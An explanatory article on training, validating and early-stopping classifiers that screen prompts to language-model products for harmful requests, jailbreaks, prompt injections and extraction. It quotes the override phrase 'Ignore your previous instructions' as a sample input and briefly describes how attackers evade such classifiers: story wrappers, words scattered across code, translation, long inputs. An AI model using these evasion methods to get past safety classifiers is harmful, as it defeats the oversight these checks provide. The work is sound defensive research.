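# Early stopping, validation and the generalisation of classifiers that screen user prompts

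## What an input classifier is and how it is trained

An input classifier is a model that scores a user's input for harm or attack before the main AI system answers it. Companies place these classifiers in front of chatbots, coding assistants and other products built on large language models because even carefully trained models do not refuse every harmful request. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) sorts malicious inputs into four families. Harmful requests are direct requests for restricted content. Jailbreaks are requests for such content that use role play or another framing to get around the model's safety training. Prompt injections are instructions meant to displace the legitimate ones, often placed inside an email or document that the system has to process. Extraction attacks are attempts to obtain hidden information about the system.

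Developers train an input classifier on labelled examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They save versions of it during training and usually keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on examples they held back. How well that version works in use depends heavily on how closely the held-back examples resemble what users and attackers later send.

### One prompt through a deployed system

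Suppose a user writes "Ignore your previous instructions" and then asks for help with something dangerous. Before the main model replies, the system passes the text to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, an openly available classifier for prompt attacks, gives a score of 1.000 for a prompt of this form and 0.001 for "Hello, world!". The system compares the score $s(x)$ of the input $x$ with a threshold $\tau$, a cut-off that the developer has fixed beforehand:

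$$\text{flag}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the flag is 0, the prompt goes on to the main model. If it is 1, the system blocks the prompt or takes some other protective step.

Many prompts are less clear-cut. A student who asks how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning a break-in, and a classifier for cyberattacks might score the question at 0.6. For such cases a developer can set two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a slower, more accurate model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the faster classifier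 or Flash alone, though with wide error bars.

Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has a similar structure. Its first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic. A flag only sends traffic to a second stage, so the first stage can tolerate many false alarms. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial that logged verdicts without acting on them. These classifiers score the prompt by itself and then keep scoring as the reply appears.

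### Small text classifiers, guard models and probes

Among classifiers that read the text itself, small ones need the least computing power. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a network of 86 million parameters built on mDeBERTa, a multilingual text encoder from Microsoft. An encoder turns text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer turns those numbers into a score. The model takes in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so developers have to split longer inputs into segments. Each segment takes about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. The model is meant to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful in any other way.

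A guard model is an input or output classifier that a developer builds by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* (2025) is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. It has 4 billion parameters and can optionally reason before giving a verdict. Some guard models screen both prompts and replies, while others, such as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), screen only prompts.

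Larger classifiers do not reliably detect more harmful prompts. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open classifiers, from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on the same 79,331 prompts and found no significant correlation between size and the share of harmful prompts caught. A 4-billion-parameter model caught the most harmful prompts, and the largest model missed three quarters of them.

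A probe does not read the text at all. It is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Since the main model computes them anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost. The simplest design, a linear probe, multiplies the activation vector $x_j$ of each of the $n$ tokens by a learned weight vector $w$ and averages the results:

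$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

Kramár and colleagues trained linear probes and more elaborate ones to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

### Training

Training starts from labelled prompts. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) used Aegis 2.0, a public collection of prompts that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Removing the redacted prompts left 29,095 for training. Other developers have a language model write the examples. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on synthetic data generated from a written description of harmful and harmless content, and *HaloGuard 1.0* uses the same method.

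For each prompt the classifier produces a probability $p$ that the prompt is harmful. The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Cross-entropy loss measures how far apart the two are:

$$L=-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

A harmful prompt adds 0.11 to the loss when $p=0.9$, 2.30 when $p=0.1$ and 4.61 when $p=0.01$, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. Guard models that output the verdict as a word use the same kind of loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct word.

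At each step, the training program takes a batch of prompts, computes the average loss and shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Alderete and colleagues used batches of 16, or 1,818 steps per epoch, and stopped after one epoch. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues trained a probe for 1,000 epochs, using the entire training set in every step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. The Aegis experiments saved one after 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 29,095 prompts.

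A classifier trained for too long can overfit, which means that it learns chance patterns in its training set, such as a phrase that occurs only in the harmful examples. The training loss keeps falling while the error on new prompts levels off or rises. To counter this, Meta adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss that discourages extreme outputs on harmless training prompts. The DeepMind team saw little or no overfitting on its validation data even after 1,000 epochs, but a validation set can reveal only failures on the prompts it contains.

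Developers therefore divide their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set, which is kept out of training, to choose among versions of the model, and the test set only to measure the version they chose. Work by Alderete and colleagues shows why the last two sets should be separate. They first compared several learning rates (the size of each weight change) on the test set, and the best rate seemed to gain between 1.04 and 1.34 percentage points. They then estimated that picking the best of several rates on that set could produce a gain of 1.03 points by itself, so they moved the choice to the validation set. They also found that 219 of the 1,964 released test prompts appeared in the training set, and removed them before scoring.

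Early stopping uses the validation set to determine how long training lasts. At regular intervals the developer scores the current model on the validation set and saves a checkpoint if the score is the best so far. Training ends after a set number of checks in a row, called the patience, without improvement, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint. If the validation losses are 0.40, 0.31, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30 and the patience is two, training ends at the fifth check and the developer keeps the third checkpoint. The method saves computing time and limits overfitting, provided that the validation score reflects how well the classifier will perform in use. Some teams instead fix the length of training in advance, as Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) did in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, where they trained for three epochs. A developer who trains for a fixed time can still use validation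 scores to choose between trained models, as the DeepMind team did when it trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

### Measuring a classifier

A classifier can miss a harmful prompt or flag a harmless one, and a confusion table shows how often each error occurs. The table below gives the results for Qwen Guard, a 4-billion-parameter guard model from Alibaba, on the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues. The figures are percentages of all prompts and add up to 100, apart from rounding.

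| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 46.0 | 8.8 |
| Harmless | 20.9 | 24.4 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, here 46.0 / (46.0 + 8.8), or 84%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 20.9 / (20.9 + 24.4), or 46%. That looks alarming, though every harmless prompt in this benchmark comes from a single dataset whose labels rest on an automatic toxicity score and not on human judgement. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 46.0 / (46.0 + 20.9), or 69%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

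$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It comes to 0.76 here.

Precision and F1 change with the mix of traffic, even if the classifier doesn't. More than half the prompts in this benchmark are harmful, but in ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, Alderete and colleagues count only 7.3% as toxic. If Qwen Guard had the same recall and false-positive rate on such traffic, its precision would drop to about 13% and its F1 to about 0.22. Accuracy is even more misleading, since a model that labels every ToxicChat prompt safe is right 92.7% of the time. The same model scores only 50% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful prompts and the share of harmless prompts classified correctly.

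All these measures also depend on what counts as flagged. Qwen Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as a flag in the table. Counting it as safe instead lowers recall from 84% to 47% and raises precision from 69% to 89%.

AUC measures a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and two harmless ones score 0.4 and 0.1, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Because AUC covers the whole range of thresholds, classifiers with similar AUCs can perform very differently at the thresholds a developer would use. Meta reports English AUCs of 0.987 for its first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the 86M version of the second, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts,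 the older model's recall was 21.2% and the newer one's was 97.5%.

### Inputs the classifier has not met before

An in-distribution input comes from the same sources as the training data. A deployed classifier also receives inputs that differ from anything in its training and validation sets, and they can differ for separate reasons.

A **rephrased** input keeps the meaning of a familiar one but changes the wording. The classifier should give the same verdict on "How do I open a lock without the key?" and "What is the way into a locked door if I have lost my key?" The person asking may not be thinking about the classifier.

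An **adversarial** input is one written to get past the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the words of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the main model to put them back together. Simple disguises can also work. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model wrap plain attack requests in a story, their selected probe missed 42% of them, up from 9%.

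A **shifted** input has a topic, language, format or date that is new to the classifier, and its sender may again have no intent to evade anything. A change in length alone can cause errors: the DeepMind team trained its probes on short prompts, and the averaging linear probe described above missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those that came with a very long body of code. The broader term distribution shift covers any difference between the inputs a classifier receives in use and those its developer trained and validated it on. An attacker can also exploit such a difference deliberately, for example by translating a request into a language the training data lacks, which makes the input both shifted and adversarial.

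### Two harms of a poor validation set

A validation set that lacks such inputs can lead a developer to keep the wrong checkpoint, and so can an overall score that hides errors on them. Szczepaniak and colleagues found an example of the second problem when they fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 to find malicious instructions hidden in documents. Between the first and third epochs, F1 on their held-out data rose from 0.934 to 0.941, while the false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. The rate stayed at or below 3% on every other source. A developer choosing by overall F1 would keep the third checkpoint, because the score combined Wikipedia with seven other sources and a gain in recall outweighed the added false positives.

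The other harm is that the developer overestimates how well the chosen version performs. Fomin trained a probe on a mixture of public datasets and got an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. When he tested on whole datasets that were left out of training, the AUC was 0.912.

Validation results can give a developer the wrong expectations, lead them to choose the wrong checkpoint, or both. Say checkpoint A has a validation recall of 95% and checkpoint B has 93%. If recall on real traffic is 20 points lower for both, A was still the right choice, but the developer expected too much of it. If A drops to 70% and B to 85%, the choice was wrong as well. When Alderete and colleagues tested their trained classifiers on two datasets, both the scores and the ranking changed. On held-out Aegis prompts, the classifiers reached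 a balanced accuracy of 78 to 85%, and all of them beat a larger language model that had a written instruction but no safety training of this sort. On WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes adversarial rewrites, they fell to between 54 and 70%, and the larger model beat every one of them.

A new, more realistic test set will correct an inflated estimate, but the developer cannot use it to recover a better checkpoint that has already been deleted.

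## Splitting the data so that validation tests something new

Setting aside a random fifth of the labelled prompts for validation is simple but works badly, because people copy attacks from one another, fill one template with many different requests and use language models to produce thousands of examples at a time. Many validation prompts then closely resemble training prompts, and a checkpoint can score well by matching them to what it saw in training. To avoid this, the developer removes duplicates, sorts the remaining prompts into groups with a common origin and assigns each whole group to training, validation or testing.

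### Removing duplicates

A developer can find exact duplicates by converting every prompt to the same case and spacing and comparing the results. Duplicates can make up most of a dataset. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) examined SecretBench, a dataset for training models that find passwords and keys in source code. Of its 97,479 samples, 67,523 were exact duplicates, and these contained only 6,837 distinct texts.

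Near duplicates differ by a few characters or words. A common way to find them is to cut each prompt into overlapping pieces of, say, five characters and compare the two sets of pieces, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, treat two prompts as near duplicates when their similarity is about 0.8 or higher. Similarity is the fraction of distinct five-character sequences that the prompts share. "Open the lock" and "open the locks" share nine of ten, so their similarity is 0.9. "Open the lock" and "open the door" share five of 13, which gives 0.38. Because a collection of 105,000 prompts has about 5.5 billion pairs, they use a method called MinHash to compute a short fingerprint of each prompt, and compare only prompts whose fingerprints partly match.

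The developer then merges the pairs into groups. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go in the same group, even if the similarity between A and C is below the cut-off. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same rule to images of malicious programs and counts a test image as leaked if its group also contains a training image.

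Comparing characters misses paraphrases, translations and encoded text, as Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, can catch some of these. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models for AI agents, used them to find the closest training example for every test instruction. On each benchmark, at least 99.7% of the instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their closest training example. To address overlap in the descriptions of the agents' tools, the team also retrained the model without the training examples whose tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks. Its results did not get systematically worse.

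Even a perfect search for duplicates would leave a larger problem, because training and validation examples from the same source can resemble each other without being duplicates. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) documents this for PIGuard, an open detector of prompt injections. PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers about code. BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half, and Liu found no string from the test half in PIGuard's data. The halves share no attacks, but they come from one generator and appear in the same kinds of documents. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 97.9% of the attacks across both halves and 95.1% in the test half alone. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant's email, banking and travel tools, it caught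 2.1%.

### Grouping prompts by origin

Suppose a developer writes three jailbreak templates and fills each with the same three requests.

| Template | Pick a lock | Forge a signature | Disable an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Play a character who explains how to …" | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| "Write a poem that teaches me to …" | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| "For a safety course, list the steps to …" | C1 | C2 | C3 |

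A random split might put A2, B3 and C1 in the validation set and leave two other prompts with each of their templates in the training set. A classifier that flags everything beginning "Play a character who" would then get A2 right without learning anything about forgery. With more variants per template, this overlap becomes almost unavoidable. If a template has ten variants and each has a one-in-five chance of going to validation, the chance that a given validation prompt has none of the other nine variants in training is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million.

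Splitting by template would put C1, C2 and C3 in validation and the other six prompts in training. The validation prompts would then have new wording around requests already seen in training. To make both new, the developer has to validate on C3 alone, train on A1, A2, B1 and B2, and leave out the other four prompts. On real collections, this excludes a lot of data. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten jailbreak techniques to 1,879 unsafe prompts, which gave 18,790 items. Holding out two techniques and 376 of the original prompts would leave 12,024 items for training and 752 for validation, with 6,014 in neither. Those 6,014 can still be used to test separately how the classifier handles a familiar request in a new disguise and a new request in a familiar one.

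Prompts by the same author can be very similar, just as prompts from the same template can. LLMail-Inject, which *CourtGuard* (2025) used for testing, consists of more than 460,000 attacks that participants submitted in an email-based challenge. A participant who finds a promising attack will probably submit many versions of it, so all submissions from one person or team should go on the same side of the split.

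The source of a prompt can be hard to establish because public datasets borrow from each other. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained its classifier on a public set of jailbreak and harmless prompts, then tested its defence on 200 prompts from a collection with a different name. The jailbreaks in the training set came from that same collection.

Grouping by date means validating on the newest prompts. This resembles deployment, where every input is newer than the training data. It also guards against a leak that rearranging older data can't fix. Goehausen and Sousa point out that the well-known injection datasets are almost certainly in the text that companies use to train language models. A guard model's underlying language model may therefore have been trained on the "unseen" prompts before the guard's developer split the data. Only prompts written after the language model's training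 data ends avoid this leak.

Standard software can keep each group in one part of the data while giving every part a similar share of harmful prompts. Goehausen and Sousa of Constellation Network, who were testing their own detector, compared such a grouped split with an ordinary random one and used the difference in F1 to estimate leakage. They also set aside 15% of each training portion for early stopping, with a patience of 40, and never used the test portion for that decision. But they balanced this validation slice by label and did not keep groups together, so it can contain near duplicates of training prompts even when the test portion does not. Grouping matters most in the validation slice for a developer who wants to stop training at the right point.

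### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Leave-one-dataset-out testing treats each source dataset as a group. The developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The most detailed study of this method for input classifiers is by Fomin, of the security company Zenity, and appeared at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

The study combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, took the final-layer activations at the last token of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression probe on them. The probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out datasets. This means that when a harmless prompt was paired with a harmful one, the probe gave the harmless prompt the higher score in about one of 250 pairs in cross-validation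 and about one of 11 on held-out datasets. The AUC was 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, so those tests did not reveal the drop either.

The gap appeared in all four language models that Fomin compared:

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on held-out datasets | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
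| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5, and rounding can't explain the discrepancy. The abstract in the conference listing of Fomin's paper gives only the 8.4-point result. The comparison of four models comes from a fuller version of the text.

Pooling scores from different probes may exaggerate the gap. Most of the datasets are wholly harmful or wholly harmless, so they have no AUC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out tests, each of which used a different probe. If one probe generally gives lower scores than another, its harmful prompts can rank below the other's harmless ones, even if either probe alone would rank them correctly. The best threshold did vary a great deal between held-out datasets.

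Accuracy on single datasets does not have this problem. For each of the six datasets with official test sets, the table compares a probe trained on other prompts from that dataset with a probe trained on none of it.

| Dataset | Official test set: prompts | Accuracy | Dataset held out: prompts | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 10,000 | 94.5% | 10,000 | 69.1% | 25.4 |
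| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 27,728 | 99.5% | 10,114 | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 5,000 | 95.8% | 5,000 | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (company emails) | 4,000 | 99.2% | 10,000 | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 116 | 80.2% | 546 | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 2,060 | 97.9% | 8,236 | 96.7% | 1.2 |

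The two accuracies in each row come from different pools of prompts, because Fomin used the official test sets whole but capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts for the held-out tests. Some of each gap may reflect a difference in how hard the prompts are. The Deepset figure is especially weak evidence, because a gap of 2.5 points on a test set of 116 is only three prompts. Gaps of 16 to 25 points on thousands of prompts are much harder to attribute to chance or prompt difficulty.

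Results on the other datasets varied just as much. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where malicious instructions arrive in the output of a tool, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A developer who held out a single dataset could have concluded that a probe generalised well or badly, depending on which dataset it was.

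Duplicates probably made the held-out results look slightly too good. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset. When one dataset is held out, copies of its prompts remain in the training data, so removing them should widen the gap, as Fomin also expects. By contrast, Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found no near duplicates across the sources in a smaller set of injection and jailbreak data.

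### How a classifier can recognise the dataset

A dataset has a recognisable style. Enron prompts look like office emails, and every Mosscap prompt follows the same system message about a secret password. After Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets, 17 datasets remained, of which six are entirely harmful and five entirely harmless. These 11 contain 61% of the prompts. A classifier that could tell only which dataset a prompt came from, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would make no mistakes on the 11 and few on BIPIA, where 95% of the prompts are harmful. It would be right about 90% of the time over the whole collection without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it would have no basis for labelling prompts from a dataset outside the collection.

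The activations clearly contain the information such a classifier would need. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, each meant to represent one recognisable concept. Accuracy on the raw activations was 89.1%.

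That does not show that the harm probe uses this information. To find out, Fomin looked at how far a probe's coefficients depend on particular datasets. Let $w_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its coefficient when dataset $i$ is missing from training. The retention of the feature is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

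If a feature's coefficient is 2.0 with all datasets included, stays between 1.8 and 2.1 when most of them are left out one at a time, but drops to 0.3 without one particular dataset, its retention is 0.15 (0.3 / 2.0). The feature matters to the probe mainly because of that dataset. Fomin called features with a retention below 0.5 shortcuts. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

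A simpler check would have missed six of the 14. They fire at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so they look like useful signs of harm, but their weight drops sharply when a particular dataset is left out.

When Fomin removed all 14 of these features, the mean AUC over the datasets with both kinds of prompt barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, presumably because other features carry the same information. Removing them should have helped if they caused the poor results on new datasets, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

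Fomin also tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma. None came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier if its internal features reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
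| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Deleting the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that signal harm, so a method that removes one would damage the other. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so a better-tuned version of one might still work.

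### What other teams have found

No independent team appears to have repeated Fomin's experiment by October 2026. Several have tested the same idea on other data.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so a probe could get every label right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On new harmful datasets it fell to between 0 and 43%, depending on the language model and the training data, while on a new harmless dataset it stayed between 79 and 95%. This is a much harsher test than Fomin's because the training data included only one harmful source.

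The same team tested for a cause more directly by having a language model replace the harmful part of each test prompt and leave the rest of the sentence intact, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When the team rephrased the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the pattern of the harmful ones, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%. At least in probes trained on data with so little variety, many classifications clearly depended on the form of the sentence.

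Some classifiers transfer well. Szczepaniak and colleagues took harmless documents from five corpora and planted malicious instructions in half of them. When given 100-word excerpts, their detector reached an AUC of at least 0.9996 even on the corpora they treated as new. Every corpus contained both classes, so identifying the corpus did not help predict the label. However, the same procedure produced all the planted instructions, so only the surrounding text was new. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on one safety dataset, WildGuardMix, transferred "relatively well" to three others, but with many false positives at the usual threshold of 0.5.

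It seems sensible to collect both harmful and harmless prompts from every source where possible, but that alone will not close the gap. Jayavibhav is half harmful and half harmless, yet it has the largest gap in Fomin's table. Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points across the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA.

Liu's study of 15 released detectors shows that the choice of benchmark can change which detector ranks best, not only how high each one scores. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all 15, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, had been trained on other data made for AI agents. Liu searched for overlap with the benchmark's attacks and found none. Even between AgentDojo and a second agent benchmark, the correlation was only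 0.28. Liu compared finished products, which differ far more than checkpoints from one training run, so the choice of benchmark could matter less for early stopping.

The study also suggests that a change in the text around an attack matters more than a change in the attack itself. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu hid the instructions in the output of a shop's product database, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the rest. Training on an attack's wording did not help once the surrounding text had changed. A validation set that contains new attacks in a familiar format may therefore be an easier test than it appears. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) trained detectors on one injection dataset, tested them on others, and likewise found AgentDojo's long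 records of agent activity the hardest to generalise to.

### Separate sources for stopping and for testing

A common design splits a pool of familiar sources at random into training, validation and test sets, then adds a few unfamiliar datasets for testing. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this with three pooled sources and three further test sets. A new source has to be in the validation set to influence the choice of checkpoint as well as the final estimate.

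A source used to decide when to stop training cannot also serve as the test, for the same reason that Alderete and colleagues stopped comparing learning rates on their test set. Suppose ten checkpoints would each catch 80% of one kind of attack, and the validation source contains 100 such attacks. By luck, some checkpoints will catch 84 of them and others 76. If the ten results were independent, the best would average about 86. Checkpoints from the same run share many mistakes, so the best score is inflated by less than this, but the developer has also picked the checkpoint that suits the quirks of this source. Fomin's AUCs for the Gemma and Qwen models are probably a little too high for the same reason. Fomin chose which layer to read by accuracy on the held-out datasets and then reported results on those datasets.

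Unfamiliar sources are also useful for choosing a layer. Across seven combinations of layer and token position in Llama, average accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from 71.6 to 82.3%, and accuracy on BIPIA ranged from 7 to 63%. Differences this large could hardly appear in cross-validation, where the AUC was 0.996.

Each training run needs separate sources for training, validation and testing. With 17 datasets, a developer could test on the first, validate on the next few and train on the rest, then shift these roles by one dataset for each new run, so that every dataset is the test set once in 17 runs. The validation sources should together contain both harmful and harmless prompts. If the developer chose when to stop by accuracy on HarmBench alone, where every prompt is harmful, a checkpoint that flags everything would get a perfect score. The average over the 17 runs measures the training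 procedure rather than any single classifier, so the developer should keep one more source untouched to test the classifier that will be deployed.

Fomin's probes took minutes per run, but fine-tuning a large guard model 17 times could be impractical. Merging the datasets into four or five groups of related sources would reduce the number of runs and make each test stricter. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, are similar, so when only one was held out, the probe had still trained on similar examples from the other.

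The same resemblance limits what we can learn from any public collection. If its datasets share methods and styles, holding one out will understate the drop in performance in real use. If they look nothing like the product's traffic, the estimate may be too high or too low. A small drop also doesn't mean that the classifier will withstand an attacker who adapts to it, because nobody wrote the held-out prompts with that classifier in mind.

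## Choosing what to monitor and when to stop

After splitting the data, the developer must decide which score to compute on the validation set and how long to keep training once that score stops improving. The default is validation loss, but F1, AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate are reasonable alternatives, and the choice of score can change which checkpoint is selected.

### Four scores that can disagree

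The validation loss is the average cross-entropy over the validation prompts. It needs no threshold and responds to every change in a probability, so it gives some information at every check. Its weakness is that a handful of confident mistakes can outweigh everything else. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 prompts right, each time giving the true label a probability of 0.8, and gets 10 wrong, giving the true label 0.4. Later in training it gets 94 right at 0.98 and 6 wrong at 0.001. The losses are

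$$L_{\text{early}}=-(0.90\ln 0.8+0.10\ln 0.4)=0.29$$

$$L_{\text{late}}=-(0.94\ln 0.98+0.06\ln 0.001)=0.43$$

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but the loss has risen by almost half. The six remaining mistakes account for 96% of the loss.

Which checkpoint is better depends on which prompts are misclassified and how they score relative to the rest. Suppose every mistake is a harmful prompt that scores too low. At the earlier checkpoint, the missed prompts score 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch every harmful prompt without a false alarm. At the later checkpoint, the missed prompts score 0.001 and the harmless ones 0.02, so any threshold low enough to catch the missed prompts would also flag every harmless one.

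| Score on the validation set | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 90% | 94% |
| F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall with no false positives | 100% | 88% |

A developer who went by accuracy or F1 would keep the later checkpoint, although the earlier one separates the two classes perfectly.

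In other cases the loss is the misleading score. If 2% of the validation labels are wrong, a classifier's loss will rise as it becomes confidently right about those prompts. At a confidence of 0.9 the wrong labels add about 0.05 to the average loss, and at 0.999 they add 0.14.

F1 depends on the threshold and the mix of prompts, and both may differ in the deployed system. It can also hide a failure on one source, such as the Wikipedia false positives of Szczepaniak and colleagues' detector.

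A classifier with a high AUC can still fail completely at the threshold used in deployment. If 1% of harmless prompts score above every harmful one and the rest score below, the classifier has an AUC of 0.99. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, it catches no harmful prompts.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate most closely measures what a deployed classifier has to do. The developer picks a rate that is acceptable for the product, perhaps 0.1% for a classifier that blocks prompts by itself and 10% for one that only sends them to a second stage, and compares checkpoints by their recall at that rate. This measure is noisy. With 1,000 harmless validation prompts, the threshold for a 1% rate depends on the ten or so that score highest, so a few odd prompts can change it a lot.

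### Separating overconfidence from poor discrimination

A rising loss can mean that the classifier is getting worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, or merely that it is becoming overconfident. Overconfidence is easy to correct after training, so Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues proposed leaving it out of the score used to decide when to stop (*Rethinking Early Stopping*, 2025).

Their method rests on an older result that splits the loss into two parts. Let $f(X)$ be the probability that the classifier gives a prompt, and let $C$ be the true share of harmful prompts among all those that receive this probability. Then

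$$\text{loss}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[d(f(X),C)\right]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[e(C)\right]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

For cross-entropy, $e(C)=-C\ln C-(1-C)\ln(1-C)$, which is the loss that remains even if the classifier outputs the true share. The term $d(f(X),C)$ is the extra loss from outputting any other value. Calibration error is zero when the output probabilities are correct, and refinement error is zero when the score completely determines the label, even if the probabilities are far from correct.

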